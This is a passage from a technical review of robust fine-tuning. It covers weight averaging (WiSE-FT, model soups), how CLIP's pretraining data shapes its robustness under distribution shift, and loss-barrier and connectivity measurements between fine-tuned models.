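| Model soup | +3.9 | +2.2 | −16.0 | −17.9 | −0.5 |

This is some of the best evidence that weight averaging works outside the CLIP family. WiSE-FT beat plain fine-tuning on all 15 backbones. On the 11 that were not trained on captions, it also made the model more accurate on the other variants than it was before fine-tuning. The soup did almost as well, with small losses only on the two ResNets. But a quarter of its weights come from the pretrained model, so its success is partly evidence for the idea behind WiSE-FT.

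Every backbone in the main comparison had already been trained on ImageNet-1K, and the variants use ImageNet's classes. Each model could therefore do the task before the experiment began, like CLIP and the JFT model in the original WiSE-FT study. The results show that averaging doesn't need captions, but they leave open what happens when the backbone has no working classifier.

Some of the scores also reflect overlap between datasets. ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing all derive from ImageNet's validation photographs. After plain fine-tuning on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet-1K model scored 99.8% on those photographs and 92.2% on the cartoon versions, which is mostly memorization. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also share images. ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are cleaner tests. When Hwang's team tuned the ImageNet-1K model on these, plain fine-tuning scored +2.9, −4.0 and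 −2.7, while WiSE-FT scored +2.5, +0.7 and +2.1. The advantage of averaging therefore remains without the most obvious overlaps.

It makes sense that penalties and averaging give similar results. *RoFt-Mol* (2025), a benchmark of robust fine-tuning for models of molecules, points out that penalizing distance from the pretrained weights is itself a kind of averaging. Take a single weight and suppose that the fine-tuning loss is a simple bowl around its best value w₁, with curvature h. A penalty of strength δ pulls the weight toward its pretrained value w₀. Minimizing the sum of the two terms, ½h(w − w₁)² + ½δ(w − w₀)², gives

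w = (h·w₁ + δ·w₀)/(h + δ)

This is the WiSE-FT formula with α = h/(h + δ). WiSE-FT uses the same α for every weight, while the penalty keeps more of the change in weights the new task depends on strongly (large h) and less in the others. With many weights, the same holds along each direction of curvature. Real losses are only roughly bowl-shaped, so the match is approximate.

### Why the LAION-2B model ended least robust

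Before tuning, the LAION-2B model, which learned from two billion image-caption pairs, averaged about 60% on the benchmark's eight datasets, while the ImageNet-1K model averaged a little over 40%. Plain fine-tuning lowered the LAION-2B model's average by 38.1 points, leaving it well below the ImageNet-1K model. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the strongest pretrained model is not necessarily the best one to start from.

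The small tuning sets, the shared learning rate and the earlier training on ImageNet could have produced this result even if such models have no general weakness.

The choice of tuning set clearly affects how much accuracy a model loses. ImageNet-Sketch, for instance, has about 50 images per class, while the full ImageNet training set has more than a thousand. When Hwang's team tuned a LAION-2B model on small subsets of ordinary ImageNet photographs, its accuracy also fell sharply. Tuning on ImageNet's validation photographs caused a similar drop, so the unusual style of the sketches and cartoons can't be the main cause. In the original WiSE-FT study, tuning CLIP on all of ImageNet lowered its accuracy on the variants by only 4.8 points.

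The learning rate is harder to judge. The main comparison used the same optimizer and learning rate (0.005) for every backbone. CLIP is sensitive to this choice, and papers that specialise in CLIP choose settings to suit it. Yuan and colleagues, for example, used a different optimizer, AdamW, with a peak rate of 0.00003. The two rates aren't directly comparable across optimizers, but a rate that suits an ImageNet model may be much too high for CLIP.

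Two details fit this explanation. The CLIP models lost robustness early in training even though they were slow to learn the new dataset. In the subset experiment, accuracy fell even on ImageNet, the task the model was training on, which a trade-off between specialization and robustness would not produce. But Hwang's team report that the collapse on small subsets persisted when they varied the learning rate and the length of training. The learning rate is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, though the gap between backbones might be much smaller if each had its own settings.

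Earlier training on ImageNet is not the main cause. Hwang's team repeated the test with CLIP models that had never been tuned on ImageNet, using classifiers built from the class names. The LAION-2B model fell from 53.5% to 16.1% and OpenAI's from 48.8% to 16.3%. A model trained on 400 million LAION pairs fell from 50.2% to 19.0%, finishing above the LAION-2B model despite starting below it.

The collapse does occur under this recipe, but it is weak evidence that a larger pretraining set makes a model less robust once each model has suitable settings. The difference between training methods is more useful to a developer with few images. The LAION-2B model lost 2.0 points when only the output layer was trained and 37.1 points with LP-FT, which goes on to train the whole network.

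### Does freezing the backbone protect robustness?

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They tuned a vision transformer on one DomainNet style at a time using seven methods and tested it on the other styles. Average accuracy on those other styles was lowest when they trained only the output layer (61%) and highest with full fine-tuning (73%). The five other methods, which each train a small number of weights inside or alongside the backbone, came close to full fine-tuning.

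This seems to conflict with the LP-FT paper by Kumar and colleagues, where training only the output layer did far better than full fine-tuning on DomainNet. But the experimental designs differ in several ways.

| | LP-FT paper | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | CLIP ResNet-50 | ViT-Base, trained on ImageNet-21K labels |
| Tuned on | Sketches | Each of six styles in turn |
| Tested on | Photographs, paintings, clip art | The other styles |
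| Choice of checkpoint | Best on reference data | Best on shifted data |
| Output layer only | 79.7 | 61 |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.5 | 73 |
| LP-FT | 80.7 | Not tested |

The backbone is the most likely reason for the clash. CLIP's features already handle drawings and paintings well, so full fine-tuning can do them a lot of damage. ImageNet-21K consists mainly of photographs, and if a model trained on it has features that don't separate classes of quick doodles, updating the backbone can fix that but training a new output layer can't. Kumar's team saw the same reversal when they switched to a weaker MoCo model. If the backbone is the reason, the two studies agree about when freezing helps.

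The choice of checkpoint may add to the difference. Li and colleagues report the highest shifted accuracy reached at any point in training, but a developer could not identify that checkpoint without labelled data from the shifted distribution. Reporting the peak favours methods whose shifted accuracy rises and then falls, though the effect was probably modest here because shifted accuracy mostly levelled off and declined only slightly.

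The absolute scores in Li's study also need some caution, and its ranking of methods is safer to use. The average of 73% for a model tuned on a single style is surprisingly high. In *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025), a larger zero-shot CLIP model averages 63.8% over all six DomainNet styles and scores 21.8% on Quickdraw, a style made up of rough doodles that is very hard for most models. The two studies may have used different classes or scoring.

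If that ranking is right, it counts against the simple rule that changing the backbone less always protects robustness, but not against LP-FT, which Li's team did not test.

### Medical segmentation

In most of these studies, a model assigns a class to an image. In segmentation, it outlines a region instead, such as an organ or tumour. Researchers often start from MedSAM, a model trained on more than a million medical images, and give it a box around the region of interest. *When Adaptation Hurts* (2026), a study of MedSAM, notes that earlier work had not systematically linked the choice of fine-tuning method to imprecise boxes and shifts between domains.

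*MedFM-Robust* (2026) covers part of this gap. It fine-tunes MedSAM and a related model, SAM-Med2D, with five methods on five datasets, then tests them on clean images and on 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, motion blur and artefacts specific to a type of scanner. The score is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. Full fine-tuning did best on clean images, at 0.89 to 0.91, and held up well under corruption. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them, was the least robust, with an average drop of 0.048, nearly twice that of full fine-tuning.

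In ImageNet-RIB, by contrast, the LAION-2B model lost 3.6 points with LoRA and 38.1 with full fine-tuning, so the ranking of the two methods evidently varies between settings. The medical result may partly reflect the choice of learning rate, since the benchmark describes only one for its segmentation experiments, 0.0001. When Li's team searched for the best rate on DomainNet, full fine-tuning needed that same rate, but LoRA needed one 2.5 to 5 times as high. The corruptions are also synthetic, and on ImageNet, robustness to synthetic corruption was a poor guide to robustness under natural shifts. A test on scans from a different hospital would be more informative.

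### Recognising other bird species

In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (October 2026) tested retention by tuning a large image-text model on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. They then measured how well it named birds from 348 other categories. The table shows its accuracy after averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights.

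| α | Birds in the tuning set | Other birds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 88.8 | 82.9 |
| 0.25 | 90.9 | 83.6 |
| 0.5 | 91.5 | 82.3 |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 78.1 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 91.1 | 71.6 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 2.2 points on the birds it covered and lowered it by 11.4 points on the others. Averaging at α = 0.5 recovered nearly all of that loss and slightly improved accuracy on the covered birds. When Onda and colleagues added written descriptions of the birds to the training captions, the loss was smaller. Averaging again recovered most of it, raising accuracy on the other birds from 76.0% to 82.0%.

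The default of α = 0.5 therefore works here for a newer and larger model than the original CLIP, and on a different kind of problem. The evidence comes from one backbone, with one training run per type of caption. That backbone is still an image-text model with high zero-shot accuracy on the task, so the result does not fill the gap left by MSN on iWildCam.

Averaging may help because it undoes part of the change in weights between an intermediate checkpoint and the final one. Across the study's 78 comparisons, which covered four backbones, accuracy on unfamiliar categories fell more when that change was larger (a correlation of 0.73), although a correlation can't establish that the change caused the drop in accuracy.

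## Experiments that vary the pretraining data

A fine-tuning method can only preserve robustness that the backbone already has, so it matters where CLIP's robustness came from. If it came from training on captions, most other backbones would have nothing similar to preserve. If it came from the pretraining images, the value of a preservation method should depend on each backbone's pretraining data. Several teams have tested these explanations by pretraining models on data they controlled.

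### Captions or images

Taori and colleagues found that most of the accurate models that beat the trend on ImageNet's variants had trained on much more data than ImageNet, though some models with extra data gained nothing. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, then tested five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which is CLIP's objective for matching images to captions.

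To isolate the effect of captions, Fang's team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a small CLIP model on the images with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend under distribution shift, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Initializing the small CLIP model with OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

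The team also tried the reverse, keeping CLIP-style images and removing most of the language. They started with a network trained on the 15 million images in YFCC without their captions. They then labeled 1.7 million of the images by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, and trained a classifier on those. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the image-caption pairs scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

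Fang's team found little support for the other possible explanations of CLIP's robustness. Contrastive training on ImageNet photographs alone produced little or no effective robustness. Some of the more than one hundred prompt variations raised it, but no more than mixing in random guesses would. Random guessing is equally inaccurate on reference and shifted data, so mixing it in can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy. The team relied on earlier work to assess the number of images. In that work, training on random subsets of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. They concluded that the training distribution explains almost all of CLIP's advantage.

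Comparing models trained on identical images is a strong design, but the captioned model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so the comparison is weak evidence about captions at CLIP's full scale. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of photographs and artwork. Both became more robust as the mixture grew more varied, but the CLIP models remained more robust than the classifiers, so captions may contribute something, though the data clearly matters more.

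### Had CLIP already seen the test images?

CLIP's training data might contain the test images, or very similar ones. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch in LAION-400M, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

The team removed more than duplicates. For each test image, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set, measuring similarity by the angle between CLIP embeddings. They then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that photograph was. After this pruning, the test set was no closer to LAION than to ImageNet. They trained a CLIP model from scratch on each of the collections pruned from about 200 million images.

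| Test set used for pruning | Images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.27 million | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 23.3 | 23.0 |

The losses were small. The pruned CLIP model still scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, while an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%. CLIP's robustness evidently did not come mainly from training on close matches to the test images.

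The paper acknowledged that this left a gap. If the test set contained a sketch of a dog, the pruning removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of most other things, so the model could still learn what sketches look like in general. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a second paper by the same group, found that at least 6.4% of the pruned collection still consisted of renditions, such as drawings and paintings.

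This time they removed renditions as a whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and used a strict threshold to collect 57 million images, almost all of them photographs. They then trained CLIP on this collection and on others of the same size. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had also removed images in the wrong style.

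| Training images (57 million in each case) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in their training data, models lost more than half their accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect a similar loss at larger scales. They say this result directly challenges their 2023 conclusion. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R came from having seen those styles in training.

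The other three ImageNet variants, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, consist of photographs. The model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness on them as models trained on all of LAION, so exposure to artwork can't explain CLIP's robustness on those sets. LAION's photographs may well include odd angles and cluttered backgrounds, but nobody has a clear rule for filtering out such images, as the 2023 paper points out for ImageNet-A.

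Models transfer some skill to styles they have never seen. In one experiment by Kempf and colleagues, CLIP scored 19.5% on sketches after training almost entirely on photographs. Adding clip art, paintings and other non-sketch styles raised this to 30.1%, about 43% of the way to the 44.3% scored by models that had also trained on sketches of the tested classes. The added styles didn't help with the rough doodles in Quickdraw, and Kempf and colleagues attribute this to a lack of features shared with other styles.

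Adding sketches of only some of the classes that were possible answers in the test slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the remaining ones, from 30.1% to 28.1%. Adding sketches of classes that were not possible answers raised accuracy to 36.9%. The model may have learned a shortcut, using sketch-like appearance as evidence for the classes it had seen sketched.

### CLIP's advantage under a corrected measure

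These results fit Shi and colleagues' finding that LAION models lose their apparent advantage when researchers predict accuracy on shifted data from two reference tests instead of one. Part of that advantage came from training on sketches and other artwork, and ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure performance on such images.

To label the second test set, which they drew from LAION, they matched captions to ImageNet class names. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the LAION test, the predicted shifted accuracy β comes from

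logit(β(x, y)) = w₁·logit(x) + w₂·logit(y) + b

Shi's team fitted the two weights and the constant to 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture of the two. The fit explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy on the logit scale when it used ImageNet accuracy alone, and 98% when it used accuracy on both tests.

They then applied the measure to models they had not used in the fit. The table shows effective robustness in percentage points, averaged over four ImageNet variants (all but ImageNet-A). The zero-shot models are public, but the fine-tuned models are smaller CLIP models that Shi's team pretrained, so the first row isn't a baseline for the other two.

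| Models pretrained on LAION | Predicted from ImageNet alone | Predicted from both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | +22.6 | +1.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | −1.3 | +2.0 |
| WiSE-FT | +8.3 | +4.7 |

Almost all of the zero-shot advantage disappears. It remains at 7.5 points on ImageNet-R but is within 1.4 points of zero on the other three sets. CLIP still recognises sketches just as well, but its accuracy on them is about what one would expect from a model with its accuracy on both kinds of data.

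WiSE-FT keeps a larger advantage, concentrated in the styles that LAION covers and ImageNet mostly lacks. The advantage is 10.2 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 7.4 on ImageNet-R, but under one point on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. This pattern is consistent with averaging mainly protecting the model's knowledge of drawings and paintings while it trains on photographs. The evidence is only suggestive, because the corrected measure may not suit averaged models and because WiSE-FT also beat plain fine-tuning by 2.6 points on ObjectNet, where artwork is irrelevant.

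### How effective robustness fades during fine-tuning

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Most of their backbones were Big Transfer (BiT) models, large Google image classifiers trained without captions. They fine-tuned some on ImageNet and others on CIFAR-10.

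Effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, peaked, and then shrank. By the end it had vanished on ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, although some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. As it shrank, the pretrained models' accuracy on shifted data kept rising, but by less than their gains in reference accuracy predicted. Networks that started from random weights never showed much effective robustness.

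Larger and more varied pretraining sets gave higher peaks in effective robustness. Matching JFT's class names to ImageNet's allowed one BiT model, pretrained on the labelled JFT collection, to classify ImageNet pictures without fine-tuning. The model was about five points less accurate on ImageNet than zero-shot CLIP but had the same effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. This supports Fang's conclusion that captions are not essential to robustness, and it shows that models other than CLIP can also have effective robustness that fine-tuning could reduce.

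Andreassen et al. also tested whether preserving a model's accuracy on its pretraining task would protect robustness. They fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10 until it reached 92% accuracy, by which time its ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but did not improve effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1. A method that prevents forgetting may therefore not improve robustness to distribution shift.

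None of the remedies they tried kept effective robustness high at high accuracy. They did not test averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones, as WiSE-FT does.

### Changing the data before tuning on wildlife photographs

The studies by Fang and Mayilvahanan tested models without fine-tuning them for a new task. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues pretrained networks on different data, fine-tuned them all on iWildCam and measured their effective robustness at new camera locations (*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, 2023). They chose iWildCam because pretraining on ImageNet was already known to help there.

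| Change to the pretraining data | Effective robustness after tuning on iWildCam |
|---|---|
| Fewer images | Falls steadily; 25,000 images still help, 5,000 do not |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes merged into 232 | Falls slightly |
| The same classes merged into 5 | Falls further, but still beats no pretraining |
| Only objects, or only animals | No difference |
| More classes with fewer images in each | No difference |
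| Fewer subtypes within each class | No difference |
| Plant and animal photographs (iNaturalist) in place of ImageNet | No difference |
| Computer-generated fractals | Much lower, but still beats no pretraining |
| Realistic images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator | Matches real photographs at 150,000 images, slightly behind at 1 million |

The amount of data mattered most, followed by how detailed the labels were. Surprisingly, when the task was to recognise animals, pretraining on household objects worked as well as pretraining on animals. General visual features seem to matter more for this shift than prior exposure to animals.

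Fang's team had ruled out data quantity as a cause of robustness, but their result is compatible with the finding that more pretraining data helps. Their evidence came from models that were each trained on one dataset, with that dataset's own test set as the reference. Andreassen's team, who also saw benefits from more pretraining data, suggest that quantity matters only when the extra data comes from a different distribution than the task data.

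The CLIP result is the most relevant to robust fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning on iWildCam, CLIP models fell on the same trend line as models pretrained on ImageNet, even though OpenAI had trained some of them on 400 million image-text pairs. Changing the pretraining set moved CLIP's scores along the line but not above it. These experiments, which Ramanujan's team call preliminary, suggest that CLIP's advantage on the ImageNet variants doesn't extend to wildlife-camera images.

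Effective robustness did not fade during fine-tuning on iWildCam, although it had in Andreassen's experiments. Throughout fine-tuning, pretrained models stayed close to the pretrained trend line, which lies above the line for models trained from scratch. If plain fine-tuning destroys little of the benefit of pretraining here, a method designed to preserve that benefit has less to recover. This may be one reason WiSE-FT has given mixed results on the dataset.

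It is unclear how far these findings extend. On the satellite images of FMoW, pretrained models and models trained from scratch share one trend line. On DomainNet, pretraining changes the line for some pairs of styles but not others. Ramanujan and colleagues could not say what distinguishes the shifts where pretraining helps.

### What a preservation method can preserve

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning methods still help on images that pretraining had not prepared the model for. For each test image, they measured how closely zero-shot CLIP matched it to the correct class name. They then fine-tuned the model on images from other styles or locations, with methods including weight averaging and penalties for moving away from the pretrained model.

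How well the model matched an image to its correct class before fine-tuning strongly predicted accuracy afterwards. Accuracy was close to perfect on the best-matched images and could be almost zero on the worst-matched. Every method did poorly on the badly matched group, and a recent leading method did slightly worse there than a combination of older ones. Having a similar-looking image in the pretraining data was a much weaker predictor, so accuracy depends mainly on whether the model learned to connect such images with the right class.

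This test is somewhat harsh, because sorting images by how well CLIP handles them will collect ambiguous or mislabelled ones that no method could be expected to get right. Some results also point the other way. Wortsman reported a gain on iWildCam, where the zero-shot model was poor at the task. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) proposes training CLIP's networks to recognise an image's style but making the final classification ignore it. The method's advantage over plain fine-tuning grew as the shifts became more severe.

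Some failures under shift come from biases in the fine-tuning data rather than from lost knowledge. Suppose that every training photograph of one species comes from a camera that only works at night. The model may learn to treat darkness as a sign of that species, and it will then fail on daytime pictures however much of its pretraining survives. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) argues from simple theory and experiments that pretraining can help a model extrapolate beyond its fine-tuning data but doesn't correct biases in that data. Those biases need separate treatment, and combining that treatment with pretraining can bring both benefits.

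Pretraining data seems to matter as much in language models. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that it determines how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another, while size, tokenizer and even architecture have little effect. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests a mechanism for retention. Its theory compares models trained on specialised data only after pretraining with models also trained on it during pretraining. In a simplified network, any feature with zero strength at the end of pretraining stays at zero through later training. Early exposure gives the model specialised features, and without it the model must build the skill from less reliable ones. Real networks can acquire new features, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

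If the pretraining data already covered a shift, a preservation method can keep what the model learned about that kind of data while it trains on something narrower. This is useful because broad pretraining doesn't protect a model by itself, as the LAION-2B model's collapse in Hwang's benchmark showed. But this kind of success is closer to retaining knowledge than to handling unfamiliar data, so it is weak evidence that the same method would help with a shift that pretraining missed. Most of the evidence from ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R may reflect retention. The gains on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A are harder to explain that way, since removing artwork or close matches from the pretraining data barely affected CLIP's performance on those datasets.

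A more direct test would be to take a CLIP model pretrained only on photographs, fine-tune it on ImageNet, and see whether WiSE-FT still improves its accuracy on sketches. Mayilvahanan's team has released the pretrained models needed to do this.

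## Theory and loss measurements: what the methods need in order to work

A backbone can have robustness worth keeping and still be a poor match for a given method. WiSE-FT needs a pretrained model that can make predictions for the task before fine-tuning. Any weight averaging needs the loss to stay low between the models it combines. The theoretical case for LP-FT assumes good pretrained features and a large shift. CLIP tuned on ImageNet largely meets these conditions, but many other settings don't.

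### A pretrained model that can attempt the task

WiSE-FT averages two complete models, so the pretrained one must have an output layer for the task. Wortsman and colleagues say the method is only possible with a backbone capable of zero-shot inference.

| Model | Output layer before fine-tuning | Can it attempt the task? |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Built from the class names | Yes |
| JFT image network, on ImageNet | Copied from matching JFT classes | Yes |
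| Language model that writes its answers | The next-word predictor from pretraining | Yes, though perhaps badly |
| Image or text classifier with new classes | Random weights | No |
| Reward model with a new scoring layer | Random weights | No |

The attempt doesn't have to be good, as WiSE-FT's original gains on satellite and wildlife-camera images showed.

A randomly initialized output layer causes two problems for weight averaging. Averaging mixes random numbers into the final layer, which a developer could avoid by starting that layer at zero. The harder problem is that the tuned output layer was trained on the tuned backbone's features, not on features halfway back to their pretrained state. Averaging therefore mainly requires an output layer that works with both the pretrained and the tuned backbone. A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights avoids this problem because the output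 layer and the restrained backbone train together.

Researchers have tried substitutes for the zero-shot model. Singh's team used a linear-probed model, with mixed results. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models on maths problems and averaged later checkpoints with an early one, saved after the first pass through the data.

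They aimed to keep a model's answers varied. Longer training raised the chance that a single answer was correct, but it also made repeated answers more alike, so a batch of 32 attempts became less likely to contain a correct one. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both are right 50% of the time on a single attempt. With four attempts per problem, the first solves 94% of problems and the second still solves 50%.

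Averaging the early and last checkpoints gave higher single-attempt accuracy than the last checkpoint and a better chance of success over many attempts than the early one, so WiSE-FT's formula can be useful without the pretrained model as an endpoint. But most of these tests used the same kind of problem as the training data, so they provide little evidence about distribution shift. An early checkpoint also can't restore anything the model lost during the first pass.

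### Low loss between the two models

For ImageNet and its five variants, Wortsman and colleagues observed that accuracy along the line between the zero-shot weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁ satisfied

Acc((1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁) ≥ (1 − α)·Acc(θ₀) + α·Acc(θ₁)

for every α from 0 to 1. The right-hand side is a floor that anyone can reach without averaging weights, by sending a random fraction α of the inputs to the fine-tuned model and the rest to the zero-shot model. In the main CLIP experiment, the two models averaged 73.4% and 68.6% on the shifted datasets, so the floor at α = 0.5 was 71.0%. WiSE-FT scored 76.9%.

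When both models are equally accurate, the inequality amounts to linear connectivity, meaning that performance doesn't get worse anywhere on the line between them. When one model is poor, the lower bound is low. With accuracies of 10% and 90%, for example, it is only 50% at α = 0.5. WiSE-FT is useful because some value of α has been observed to beat both models, which linear connectivity alone doesn't imply.

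The inequality need not hold for a deep network. In a one-layer model, averaging the weights averages the scores, so with the usual training loss, the averaged model's loss can't exceed the average of the two models' losses. This argument fails for deeper networks because they multiply the weights of successive layers together. For example, a network that computes a·b·x returns x both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1, but averaging those weights gives a = b = 0, and the network then returns zero for every input. The activation functions between layers in real networks can also make averaging fail.

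Researchers measure such failures with the barrier height, which is the furthest that the loss L rises above a straight line drawn between its values at the two ends:

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

This can miss a barrier between two valleys. Suppose that the loss is 1.0 at both ends, 0.2 at one quarter and three quarters of the way along, and 0.6 in the middle. The loss never exceeds 1.0, so the barrier height is zero, even though a ridge separates the two low points. The convexity gap, which Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, is the largest barrier height on any segment of the line:

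CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over β, γ of BH(γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂, βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂)

In the example it is 0.4, from the segment between the two valleys.

Whether two networks are connected depends heavily on how much training they share. *Model Merging* (2026) describes how Frankle and colleagues trained copies of one network on the same data in different random orders. Standard vision models became stable early in training, and copies that separated after that point ended up linearly connected. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues found that extremely small changes to the weights at the start of training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, but that this sensitivity faded quickly. Because fine-tuned models share all of their pretraining, one might expect them always to be connected, as earlier work on images had suggested.

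### BERT models in separate basins

Juneja's team found counterexamples in text classification. Their main comparisons covered 100 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 fine-tuned on QQP, where it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Within each set, the copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data.

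The team measured the loss on 512 examples at steps of one tenth along the line between each pair of models, then grouped the models by convexity gap. On both tasks the models fell into two groups. Lines between models in the same group had small gaps, while lines between models in different groups often crossed a clear barrier. Each group is called a basin because its models appear to share one region of low loss.

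The groups also behaved differently on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. A model can do well on MNLI by assuming that one sentence follows from another whenever they use the same words. That shortcut fails on a pair such as "The lawyer thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the lawyer". The HANS test set includes many such pairs, and PAWS-QQP includes similar pairs of reordered questions. The table gives average scores in percent. The QQP scores are F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

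| Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (reference) | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| HANS, misleading word overlap | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP (reference) | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| PAWS-QQP | 43.6 | 42.4 |

The two MNLI groups differ by only half a point on reference data but by about 20 points on HANS. The 12 models in the smaller group treat sentences almost as unordered lists of words. The larger group does better but is hardly robust, since guessing would score 50% on these pairs. Its models tend to rely on a different shortcut, labeling the second sentence as entailed whenever it appears as a grammatical unit within the first.

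The QQP evidence is weaker. The groups differ by only about a point on PAWS-QQP, and accuracy on reference data predicts the grouping better. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of 48 models was disconnected from the others, and it happened to generalize best.

Longer training is unlikely to move a model out of the wrong basin. As training continued, models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger QQP group, but those near the centre of either group moved further in. Juneja and colleagues also tried reordering the neurons of one model to match another's, which can remove barriers between some image networks, but they found no reordering that helped.

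These lines all join two fine-tuned models, so the findings are directly relevant to model soups. Averaging models from different basins can produce a model that lies on the barrier between them and is less accurate even on reference data. The team suggest this may explain why weight averaging had worked less well for text classifiers than for image models. A greedy soup is partly protected because it rejects any model that lowers its accuracy on held-out reference data.

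For WiSE-FT, the evidence is only indirect. WiSE-FT interpolates between the pretrained model and one fine-tuned model, and two fine-tuned models in separate basins could each have no loss barrier between them and their shared pretrained model. Juneja's experiments couldn't test this properly because pretrained BERT with a random output layer has no useful accuracy on MNLI.

*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP with three seeds, each giving it a different training set with one example per class. Linear interpolation between the resulting models' weights showed no sign of a loss barrier on satellite images or pet photographs. On the satellite images, the best interpolated model's test loss was on average about 0.07 lower than the better endpoint's. But with so few training examples, the models may not have moved far enough apart for a barrier to appear.

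### Connectivity in larger language models

BERT is small by current standards, and better pretraining may reduce the problem. Juneja's team repeated the MNLI test with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained for longer. The RoBERTa models did better on HANS and formed no clear groups. But the barriers between them were about as large as those between the BERT models, so averaging them still wasn't safe.

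Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured loss along a path much closer to the WiSE-FT line, from a base language model to its post-trained version, which is trained further to follow instructions. For four pairs of models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the loss on Wikipedia text changed steadily along the path, without a barrier. The base models' loss was 0.04 to 0.09 lower than the post-trained models'. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) also reports no sharp barriers between base and post-trained models, or between smaller models distilled from them.

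The loss rose more for some other pairs. With Llama-3.2-1B, it rose by about 2.7 along the path toward the base model. With two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had extensive further training on code or maths, it rose by 6.7 to 7.8. The weights of these two versions had also moved much further from the base model. Their cosine similarity to it, where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction, was between 0.52 and 0.75, compared with more than 0.99 for the ordinary post-trained versions.

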